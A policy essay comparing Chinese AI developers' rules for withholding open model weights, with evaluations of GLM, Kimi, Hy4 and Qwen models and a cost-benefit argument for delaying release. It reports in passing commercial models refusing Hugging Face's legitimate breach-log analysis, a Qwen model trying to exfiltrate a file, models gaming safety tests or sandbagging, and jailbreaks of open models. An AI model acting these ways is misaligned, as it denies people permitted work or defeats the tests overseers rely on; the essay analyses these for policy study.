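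These benefits give DeepSeek a reason to ask how much danger a particular release would add. If attackers can already download a model that is better at hacking than DeepSeek's new one, withholding the new model would deprive defenders and researchers of some benefits while doing little to hinder attackers. A fixed limit on ability doesn't account for this. Once one developer had released a model above the limit, every other developer would still have to keep comparable models private, with little gain in safety. Relative tiers also let DeepSeek avoid specifying exactly how much ability is too much, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

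This is a strong argument, and it explains why DeepSeek records each model's marginal contribution to risk. But it holds only if benchmark scores are a good measure of what a model adds, and they may not be. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), so running it takes powerful hardware. A DeepSeek model with a slightly lower score that ran on an ordinary desktop computer would be L1, yet it could give far more people similar abilities. The same goes for a model that was easier to retrain.

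Small additions can also accumulate. Ten models that are each a little weaker than the strongest one give an attacker ten chances to find one that is good at a particular step. DeepSeek requires cumulative contribution to be recorded, which suggests that it has considered this. But the tiers don't reflect this accumulation, because they depend on how each model compares with the strongest one, not with everything already available.

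The earlier release may also have been a mistake. Fasano and colleagues easily bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.3, for example. DeepSeek can't undo the earlier release and is right to take account of it. But under the L1 rule, that release is a reason to skip the red-line analysis, when a dangerous model in circulation might equally be a reason for more care with the next one.

DeepSeek applies the same tiers to cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a relative threshold is easier to justify for cyberattacks, where the danger should shrink as software makers fix flaws.

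The boundary between L2 and L3 moves too. As American companies release better closed models, a DeepSeek model needs more ability to count as L3, although the harm it could do stays the same. If those companies slow down, the boundary stops moving and DeepSeek can reach it sooner, which could make its rule stricter. A slowdown is plausible, since Liu reported that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January for safety reasons. The rule could also become looser if another Chinese developer releases a model hastily.

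Relative tiers seem useful for deciding how much scrutiny a model should get, but they don't seem to justify skipping an assessment of its absolute danger. DeepSeek partly accepts this, since it promises to stop any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable, whatever the tier. The promise would be more convincing if DeepSeek always required a red-line analysis for chemical and biological risks, even at L1.

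### Has DeepSeek judged any model under the policy?

No DeepSeek model is known to have gone through the new procedure. The company released V4 Pro 0813 almost four months before it published the policy. Concordia AI's assessment came out about a week before the policy and did not assign the model a tier.

Concordia AI tested V4 Pro 0813 in five areas, because it counts biological and chemical risks separately. The model was below both the best open-weight and the best closed models in all five. The comparison included GLM-5.3. These results suggest that the model would now be L1 in every area, so DeepSeek could publish it without asking the committee.

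However, Concordia AI found that the model could help users find and exploit software flaws, although it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model also beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks and might help people solve problems in laboratory work. Concordia AI stressed that weaker dangerous abilities "do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk", and was especially concerned about open weights without external filters. DeepSeek's tiers measure only dangerous abilities, so the L1 assessment would have to detect deployment risk.

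It is slightly uncertain whether the policy is still in effect. The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the day after publication, which could mean anything from a routine correction to a change of mind. ChinaTechNews still described it as the company's policy on 5 December. DeepSeek's next release should help settle the matter, because its model card has to include the promised statement. If the statement is missing, DeepSeek has either dropped the policy or failed to follow it.

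## Do other Chinese developers set conditions?

Moonshot has come closest to setting a condition. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, almost six weeks before DeepSeek published its policy, it wrote that it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Tencent and Alibaba announced measures against misuse in November, but news coverage of their launches mentions no level of danger at which either company would withhold weights.

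Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship private, but companies often do this so that they can sell access to a model. Unless the decision was made under a safety rule, it isn't evidence of a withholding condition and shows little about what a company would do with a dangerous model it wanted to publish.

### Moonshot's aim for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot signed neither the December 2024 commitments nor the Seoul commitments, but its one sentence about the cyber frontier is more specific about weights than either text. It describes a circumstance and what should follow. However, the word "aim" weakens the sentence by leaving Moonshot free to make an exception, and the sentence appeared in a launch post rather than a safety framework.

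Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported for Reuters that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. It did so because, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced this unplanned improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning (where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success), and removed both.

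It then measured the effect on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with that data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version intended for release solved 81.0%.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the trimmed model still solved about nine tasks for every ten the other version solved, and it outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3. Maier welcomed the comparison as rare and worth having, but thought an 81% success rate was high for a model anyone would be able to download.

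A user with enough computing power could still retrain the model on security tasks. The 90.5% score is a rough guide to what retraining might achieve, so it is arguably the more relevant number for an open release. Neither Baptista nor Maier mentions a test in which Moonshot retrained the trimmed model as an attacker might.

Moonshot's trigger, like DeepSeek's tiers, compares a model with others, but it is considerably looser. For example, a new open model that scored 70% on ExploitBench would be far ahead of GLM-5.3, the best open model in Zhipu's table, but it would not extend the absolute frontier because the leading closed models score higher. Moonshot could publish such a model without departing from its aim, while DeepSeek would have to put it in L2 and get its committee's approval.

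The frontier is a poor measure of what attackers can already do, because an open model that is somewhat less capable than the leading closed ones, but has none of their controls, could easily be more useful to a criminal. Moonshot responds that open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that capability should spread gradually. That is a reasonable case for publishing a model behind the frontier, but it doesn't settle how far behind the model should be.

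Moonshot gave a partial answer, stating that K3.1 Pro was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. As a standing rule, this would improve on the general aim, because defenders would have at least three months to use the stronger closed models first. Software makers usually get about that long to fix a reported flaw. As Maier describes it, though, Moonshot's statement covers only one model, and the company could apply a different interval to the next.

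The comparison also rests on Moonshot's own test. A joint outside evaluation of the earlier model by the British and American government bodies that test AI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". But K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, which raised its hacking ability, so the July result can't be assumed to hold for K3.1 Pro.

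Moonshot wrote on its Kimi blog that the hosted service was available on launch day and that the weights would follow by 4 November. This left time for a new check, because outsiders could read the company's figures and test the hosted model before the release date. Unlike Zhipu with GLM-5.3, Moonshot had finished its own measurements when it set that date. However, neither news account of K3.1 Pro identifies who at Moonshot judges whether a model extends the frontier, or mentions any outside finding that would postpone a release. The aim covers only cyber capability, so it would not apply to a model that was unusually helpful with a biological weapon.

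### Tencent's tests of Hy4

Tencent promised more disclosure. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, it said it would release the weights and system cards (documents on a model's abilities, tests and risks) "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). It also promised safeguards throughout training and release, with an emphasis on cybersecurity and biological safety.

Some of these safeguards affect the weights themselves. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reported that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data used in training to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research.

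Tencent published the weights on 20 November under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use and modification, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Tencent also released a safety evaluation card and resources for fine-tuning the model. Those resources help ordinary customers, but they also make it more important that the safety tests cover fine-tuned versions.

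In the Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) described Tencent's 81-page system card, which included independent evaluations of frontier risks. She wrote that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to publish one like it. The independent evaluations are a stronger answer to the question about testing than Moonshot's internal benchmark, because outside evaluators have less reason to want the launch to go ahead.

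Testing is still only the first of the four promises a developer can make. Neither Thorbecke nor TechNode mentions a result that would have led Tencent to keep Hy4's weights private. Tencent announced on launch day that it would publish them within days. It may well have had reassuring results by then, but a reader would need to know which results it would have considered worrying and how it would have responded to them.

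The 16 days between the hosted launch and the release of the weights are not good evidence of a withholding condition either, because short gaps like this seem fairly normal. Moonshot planned 11-day gaps for Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 falls within the same range, and was unusual more because Zhipu publicly gave a safety reason than because of its length.

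Any future rule would also need to address self-improvement, which Tencent advertised as one of Hy4's strengths. Tencent wrote that the model was entering the next stage of "Recursive Self-Improvement", meaning that AI helps to develop better AI, and that it had optimised the systems used to train smaller models. What Tencent described is a long way from a model that builds its successor without supervision, but DeepSeek lists building or improving AI without human direction among its loss-of-control behaviours. A condition limited to cyber and biological risks could miss a later model that was dangerous mainly because of its ability to improve AI.

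### Why did Alibaba keep Qwen4-Max closed?

Stan (2026) reported in The Next Web article *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba launched its new flagship on 16 November through its own apps and a paid API. Alibaba kept training data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

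For now, these measures protect only a hosted service, but both would carry over if Alibaba later published the weights. Stan describes the closed weights and the safety measures as separate features of the launch and does not present one as the reason for the other.

Alibaba's record suggests that business strongly influenced its decisions about releasing weights. The company had kept its top Qwen models closed since late 2025, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, but it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. Another DeepLearning.AI article, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, presented that release as an answer to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had appeared a few weeks earlier. Three months later, Alibaba withheld the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max. Competition explains this sequence. A safety rule could also explain it if Qwen4-Max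 had crossed some threshold that Qwen3.8-Max had not, but Alibaba would have to say what the threshold was.

Commercial incentives also differ between companies. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that open release brings Chinese start-ups attention while they look for investment and talent. Their limited supply of chips makes it hard to serve users while training the next model, so it helps if customers can run the weights elsewhere. Alibaba has a large cloud business and needs this help less. It charges $1.50 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max. Other hosts could undercut those prices if they had the weights, as Liang had pointed out to DeepSeek's investors.

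Thorbecke is more generous, listing Alibaba's decision to keep its more powerful version closed among the signs that Chinese companies were taking safety more seriously. Safety may have contributed to the decision, since Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had said in October that when it tested Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a closed environment, the model attempted to send a file to a Beijing server. Still, a company that keeps a model closed for both safety and business reasons can open the next one when the business reason disappears, unless it has committed to withholding models on safety grounds.

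It is also unclear how much the data removal achieved. Alibaba tried to separate defensive skills from offensive ones, and Tencent likewise said it trained Hy4 on defensive security data. Zhipu's experience with GLM-5.3 suggests these skills are hard to separate. Moonshot removed security data more broadly, and its model still solved 81% of its exploit tasks. Without a similar comparison for Qwen4-Max or Hy4, it would be optimistic to assume that a narrower removal did more.

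The three disclosures compare as follows. "None reported" means that the coverage of the launch mentions nothing on the point.

| | Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tencent, Hy4 | Alibaba, Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in 2026 | 24 October | 4 November | 16 November |
| Access | Hosted, with weights promised by 4 November | Hosted, with weights from 20 November | Hosted only |
| Trigger for withholding weights | Extending the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" | None reported | None reported |
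| Testing | Internal exploit test, with and without the data removal | Includes independent evaluations of frontier risks | None reported for dangerous abilities |
| Who decides | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| What follows | An aim not to release the weights | None reported | None reported; weights closed without a reported safety reason |
| What outsiders learn | Test scores and a short explanation | An 81-page system card | A description of the safety measures |

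### MiniMax, ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun

Of these four, MiniMax has made the most demanding promise, because it signed the Seoul commitments. Like Zhipu, it has promised to write a condition but has no known thresholds to put in it.

Baidu and ByteDance's Volcano Engine signed only the December 2024 commitments, and StepFun signed neither text. At the end of 2025, METR's index of published frameworks included none from any of the four.

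The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed nine Chinese developers, including these four, and found published safety-test results for 3.6% of their models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Published results are evidence of testing, but they don't show whether a developer has set conditions for withholding weights.

### A framework that developers could adopt

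A developer that wanted to write a condition could start from an existing framework. DeepSeek took its red-line categories from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, ChinaTechNews reported. Concordia AI published that framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

The two organisations published the first version in July 2025. It covers risks including cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Below each red line, it adds a yellow line as an early warning. A developer can deploy a model below the yellow line normally while continuing to monitor it. If the model is between the yellow and red lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control access. If the model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

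The first version bases these judgements on the environment in which the model operates, the people or systems that might cause harm, and the abilities that would let them do it. This helps with decisions about weights, because publishing them changes the first two even though the model's abilities stay the same. A hosted model with monitored users might fall in the middle zone, while the same model could cross the red line if anyone could download and retrain it. The middle zone's "controlled" deployment is also hard to reconcile with publishing weights at all, so a developer that took it literally would keep many models hosted well before they reached a red line.

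The framework is a model that binds developers only if they adopt it, and they can adopt it in part. DeepSeek took its risk categories but leaves the judgements to its own experts and committee. Another company could use the same categories in its tests but leave out the instruction to suspend deployment. It could then truthfully say that it used the framework, even though it had no condition for withholding weights.

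Developers may also draw on the government's separate AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0 came out in September 2025 and version 3.0 a year later. Thorbecke reported that version 3.0 explicitly adds loss-of-control risks. That gives developers an official reason to test for behaviour such as resisting shutdown, which the December 2024 commitments don't mention. But naming a risk doesn't establish which test result should keep a model's weights private.

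## What does silence imply when release cannot be undone?

DeepSeek has published a condition for withholding weights, and Moonshot has stated a looser aim. Other Chinese developers are not known to have said when they would withhold a model's weights. A developer's silence may mean that it has no rule, that it has one it hasn't published, or that it considered the question and decided not to bind itself.

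For a hosted service, which explanation is right matters fairly little, because the developer can still write a rule after something goes wrong. A developer that publishes weights needs the rule before release.

### What the record of testing suggests

A company with no rule for withholding weights has less reason to run the tests such a rule would depend on, and Chinese developers have published very few safety results. China Economic Review reported that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match only 31 (3.6%) to a published safety result, and only nine (1.1%) had one by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

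The other 22 results appeared after launch. If the weights were already public by then, an outsider who found something alarming in the results could no longer ask the developer to withhold the model.

The count is much better evidence about disclosure than about testing, since companies could have tested in private. It also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published tests for severe risks, and presumably includes many small models that nobody would expect to help with a weapon. Without a matching count for American developers, it can't show how unusual the Chinese companies are.

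DeepSeek is the best-known case of possible private testing. A news report in September 2025 cited an anonymous source who claimed the company tested its models for frontier risks, the most severe dangers of advanced AI, without publishing the results. On the forum LessWrong, a writer in *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* put the chance that DeepSeek ran state-of-the-art tests internally at less than one in five, and objected to the secrecy even if it did. That estimate is a personal guess, and a company can run useful tests that fall short of the state of the art.

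DeepSeek's December 2026 policy makes the source's claim somewhat easier to believe, because a company would find it hard to design tests in four risk areas without earlier practice. But the source described tests rather than a rule, and a developer can measure a danger for years without deciding what level is unacceptable.

Zhipu may have a private rule, since it told the Future of Life Institute that it had a written policy on notifying a regulator about models above its unacceptable-risk level. In December 2025 the institute credited Zhipu with sharing more about how it assesses risk, but the institute's reviewers still thought that companies across the industry gave too little attention to important kinds of risk in their disclosures.

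A wish to keep its freedom better explains Tencent's silence. Tencent published an 81-page system card with independent evaluations, so it has clearly thought about severe risks and probably didn't overlook which result would stop a release. Moonshot's use of the word "aim" also looks deliberate.

Some people in the industry want this freedom on principle. In September 2026, a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, spread widely in China. Liu feared that a few companies would control the best AI and everyone else would get feeble versions. He wanted "the most frontier intelligence" to reach everyone openly and cheaply (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*), and he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. To someone with this view, withholding any model helps the closed companies. Yet DeepSeek published a condition for withholding weights less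 than three months later, so a company can evidently hold Liu's general view and still make an exception.

Developers may also expect the government to decide for them. In *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, Shen (2026) reports that Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, thought China might come to see open models with severe cyber and biological risks as too dangerous to release. A company that expects the government to block such releases has less reason to restrict itself first.

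The reason for the silence probably differs by company. DeepSeek may well have been working towards a rule before it published one, while Tencent seems more likely to be keeping its options open. For developers that disclose almost nothing about severe risks, the simplest explanation is that they have no rule. Whatever the reason, outsiders can't predict whether a dangerous model would stay private.

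The usual alternative is an if-then commitment, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes. A developer promises in advance to take a given precaution if a model reaches a given ability. Whether such a promise is worth making about weights depends on what the developer could gain by waiting.

### When is waiting worth its cost?

The basic logic of irreversible decisions, such as releasing model weights, comes from economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits are uncertain and nobody can reverse the development. They showed that if better information will arrive later, developing now has an added disadvantage, because it removes the chance to act on that information. This is true even for a decision-maker who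 doesn't mind risk.

The same reasoning applies to weights, step by step:

1. Before release, a developer doesn't know exactly how dangerous its model is.
2. More testing, or experience with a hosted version, will remove some of that uncertainty.
3. A developer that still has the only copies can respond to bad news by keeping them.
4. A developer that has already published gets the same news but can't act on it in that way.
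5. Publishing early therefore gives up something valuable, and makes sense only if waiting would cost more.

Waiting is worthwhile when p × H > C, where p is the chance that evidence gathered while waiting reveals a severe harm. H is the harm the developer would then avoid by having waited, minus any benefits people would lose if the model stayed private. C is the loss from the delay, including the good the model would have done in the meantime.

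The figures below are invented, in arbitrary units, and compare a month's wait for the same model under two kinds of release.

| Invented example | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a month of testing reveals a severe harm (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Harm avoided by having waited (H) | 50 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm avoided (p × H) | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of a month's delay (C) | 5 | 5 |
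| Better choice | Release now | Wait |

The two cases differ only in H. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it after a month, so waiting would have prevented only that month's harm. With published weights, the harm continues for as long as people use the copies. Waiting is worthwhile when p exceeds C divided by H, which is 10% for the hosted model and 0.5% for the weights. On these numbers, the probability of danger at which a developer should wait is twenty times lower if it plans to publish the weights.

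A hosted model can still be unsafe. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit Far.ai had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix these weaknesses for every user at once, which is why the hosted model's H is so much lower.

The quality of the tests matters as much as the length of the wait. The 2% value for p could combine a 4% chance that the model is dangerous with a 50% chance that tests would detect the danger. If the tests had only a 10% chance of detecting it, p would fall to 0.4%, and the expected benefit of delaying the release of the weights would fall to 4, less than what is lost by waiting. A delay with poor tests therefore loses more than it gains, unless people use the time to fix software or make other preparations.

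The developer must also be willing to act on the results. If it would publish the weights whatever the tests found, learning more avoids no harm, and H is zero. This is why silence matters when a developer delays release. A developer that delays without deciding what would make it withhold the weights, as Zhipu apparently did with GLM-5.3, bears the drawbacks of delay but may not use the chance to change its mind.

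The argument doesn't justify waiting forever. Suppose the first month of tests finds nothing and lowers p for a second month to 0.3%. The expected benefit of waiting another month is then 3, less than the loss of 5 from the delay, so the developer should publish.

It does, however, suggest that developers left to themselves will tend not to wait long enough. A company bears much of the loss from delay, in attention and customers, while strangers would suffer most of the harm. If it bore the whole loss of 5 but only 1% of the expected harm of 20, it would compare 5 with 0.2 and publish immediately. Even staff who are sincere about safety could face that pressure on launch day, so a rule they settle beforehand is useful.

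Nobody can estimate p or H precisely for a real model, and reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of ten or more. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which disagreements matter than for deciding whether to publish. In the first example, if H were 200 instead of 1,000, the expected benefit of waiting would be 4, and publishing would be the better choice.

### What would waiting have revealed about GLM-5.2?

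Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is a good test of the argument because several outside groups evaluated it soon after release. Zhipu published the weights on 16 June 2026. It had reported no benchmark results for the model's cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. The assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release.

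CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In cybersecurity it was closer to the frontier, roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. But it scored only 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 ever achieved a full exploit, while leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks.

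The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion by other methods. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The higher one comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and real networks have active defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found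 the model strongest on bounded technical tasks.

Lower prices partly offset the gap in ability. AISI estimated that one long run of the network simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek's less capable V4-Pro, and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker who can afford many more attempts may make up for some failures.

The findings on refusals seem to conflict. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks.

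The difference probably comes from how the tasks were worded. CAISI gave its 30 requests a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. When it gave GLM-5.2 ten technical exploit-building tasks, the model never refused, which agrees with SaferAI's result. The model seems to have responded more to stated bad intentions, which an attacker can easily leave out, than to dangerous work.

GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models CAISI tested, but far more than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were right. It called its refusal results a lower bound on misuse because it tested the model only through prompts.

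A three-week wait probably wouldn't have changed Zhipu's decision on cybersecurity grounds. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models and moderately ahead of the models people could already download. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.6's predecessor, Opus 4.5. A developer with a sensible rule for withholding weights could have seen those results and still released the model.

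The biological risk is less clear than the hacking risk. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks, and CAISI's biology test didn't measure the accuracy that would matter to someone trying to cause harm. A cautious developer would have wanted to know that accuracy before release, and this was a stronger reason to wait than anything the two institutes found about hacking.

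CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so publishing the weights produced some of the evidence that Zhipu might have waited for. Zhipu could have given testers private copies first. It might not have wanted to give them to an American government body, but Chinese evaluators or universities would have been easier choices. Private testing would not match the scrutiny of thousands of users, though it could catch the most serious problems before Zhipu decided whether to publish the weights.

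### Do the benefits to defenders outweigh the risk?

In July 2026, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at its platform. Commercial models had refused to process the logs, which contained real attack commands, because the models' guardrails couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Running GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure also let Hugging Face keep the sensitive data in-house.

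SaferAI was worried that GLM-5.2 would handle attack material, but this also made the model useful to Hugging Face. Better refusals might have made it useless to Hugging Face, as the commercial models were. The lack of refusals benefits people who defend computer systems.

Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

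Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations like his own, with skilled staff and the hardware to run a very large model. Papadatos is more persuasive about everyone else. A hospital with old software and a small IT department gains little from being able to download GLM-5.2, though it could benefit if others use the model to fix software the hospital runs.

Within about a week of the model's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-generated malware and attack code in circulation wasn't very good. He thought attackers were not yet skilled enough at using AI to achieve their ambitions.

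This evidence supports publishing GLM-5.2 more than withholding it, at least on cybersecurity, but it doesn't show that an immediate release was necessary. If Zhipu had waited until CAISI's assessment of 8 July, Hugging Face would probably still have had the model in time, since it disclosed the breach in mid-July. The benefit to defenders is a much stronger argument against permanently withholding the model than against waiting a few weeks, because defenders would still get most of that benefit after a short delay.

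The defensive argument for publishing weights also weakens as a model becomes better at tasks that could cause harm defenders can't quickly repair, such as work on pathogens. A developer could give selected researchers private access to such a model and keep most of the defensive benefit without publishing the weights.

Opponents of an outright ban on Chinese models can accept this. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* defended open models with the Hugging Face case but still supported safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. By contrast, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* stressed that CAISI had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and found significant security weaknesses. In one case, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Those results are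 a good reason for testing, but they measure a model's willingness to help with such requests, which matters less than its ability when the weights are released.

### What if an equally dangerous model is already public?

Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can download an equally dangerous one. In the invented example, suppose that withholding the weights would prevent only 5% of the harm, because attackers would cause the rest with the older model. H falls from 1,000 to 50 and the expected benefit of waiting falls to 1, so the developer should publish.

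This objection holds for any model that adds no real danger to what people can already download, and DeepSeek's relative tiers reflect it. But the risk depends heavily on which abilities the models share. An article in Lawfare made this point about an earlier DeepSeek model that had matched OpenAI's o1. It argued that the match posed little specific risk because the shared abilities were general reasoning skills. The risk would be greater if a downloadable model matched a closed one in helping people cause harm with biological weapons.

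The objection fails for the first open model with such an ability, because no equivalent open model is available yet. A developer might reply that a competitor will soon release one anyway. Liu Shengyu reasoned similarly about his own work, writing that other companies' models would still develop if he slowed down.

The strength of this reply depends on how soon the competitor would publish and when the harm would happen. A three-month delay may prevent a great deal of harm from cyberattacks if software makers use the time to fix the most serious flaws, but much less from a danger that lasts for decades. Also, if every developer assumes that another will publish, the most dangerous model becomes public as soon as the least patient developer can build it. Published conditions for withholding weights could help a little, since a company that can read its competitors' rules has some reason to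 expect them to wait as well.

### Does the lag behind closed models give enough time?

Even without a rule, there is some delay, because open models have so far reached a given level of ability after closed ones. AISI regards this gap as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses first. The gap is four to seven months, long enough for one or two of the usual 90-day repair periods.

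The lag is a fair reason to worry less about a model that is clearly behind, such as GLM-5.2. But it is a poor substitute for a withholding condition, because no developer controls it. AISI found that the gap had narrowed and warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Four months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one count of working exploits.

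The gap could also widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested in late November that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months because of export controls, chip problems and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). That would give defenders more time. But a Chinese developer that counts on this delay is relying on American export controls more than on a safety plan of its own.

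Preparation also requires access to the stronger model and enough time and skill to use it. Closed models blocked Hugging Face when it needed them. The argument also applies mainly to cybersecurity. Seven months is long enough to repair a lot of software but not to prepare the world for a new biological threat, and AISI cautioned against extending its results to other abilities.

### Are vague rules safer than precise ones?

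A developer might keep its rule vague or unwritten because the field moves quickly. An exact test score can become meaningless within months as tests get easier or models gain abilities that nobody thought to measure. This is a good argument against fixing a number permanently. Even the better-known frameworks are often imprecise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that published frameworks "have weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

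But a developer can adapt a vague rule in either direction, including towards releasing a model it badly wants to launch. It can get most of the same flexibility by publishing a specific rule, reviewing it every few months and explaining each change. Meta's change log shows that this is possible, whatever one thinks of the changes. The case for vagueness is reasonably strong for hosted models, because the developer can correct a bad judgement later. But releasing weights that would give attackers a new and serious ability cannot be undone, so the developer gains much less from deciding late.

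A more technical worry is that developers will game published thresholds, for example by training a model to score just below them. Models may also distort test results. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no "evaluation awareness", the ability to notice that they are in a test, to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

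Evaluation awareness is a serious problem for any rule that depends on tests, but a model can recognise an artificial situation whether or not its developer has published a threshold. The problem also affects measures of a model's tendencies more than measures of its abilities. A working exploit built by a model is harder to dismiss than evidence about its tendencies, though a model could still hide an ability by failing on purpose.

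Developers can reduce the other kind of gaming by publishing the rule and keeping the test questions private. CAISI already does this in part. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did worse than that on CAISI's own private software test, scoring 41.7% against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Private tests could also reveal a danger that a developer had missed or played down.

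A developer could promise to withhold any model that gives an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon, and let outside experts choose the test tasks. It would then know what it had to avoid without knowing which questions to train for. A company that doesn't publish its threshold can game its own rule more easily, because it can choose the threshold after seeing the model's score.
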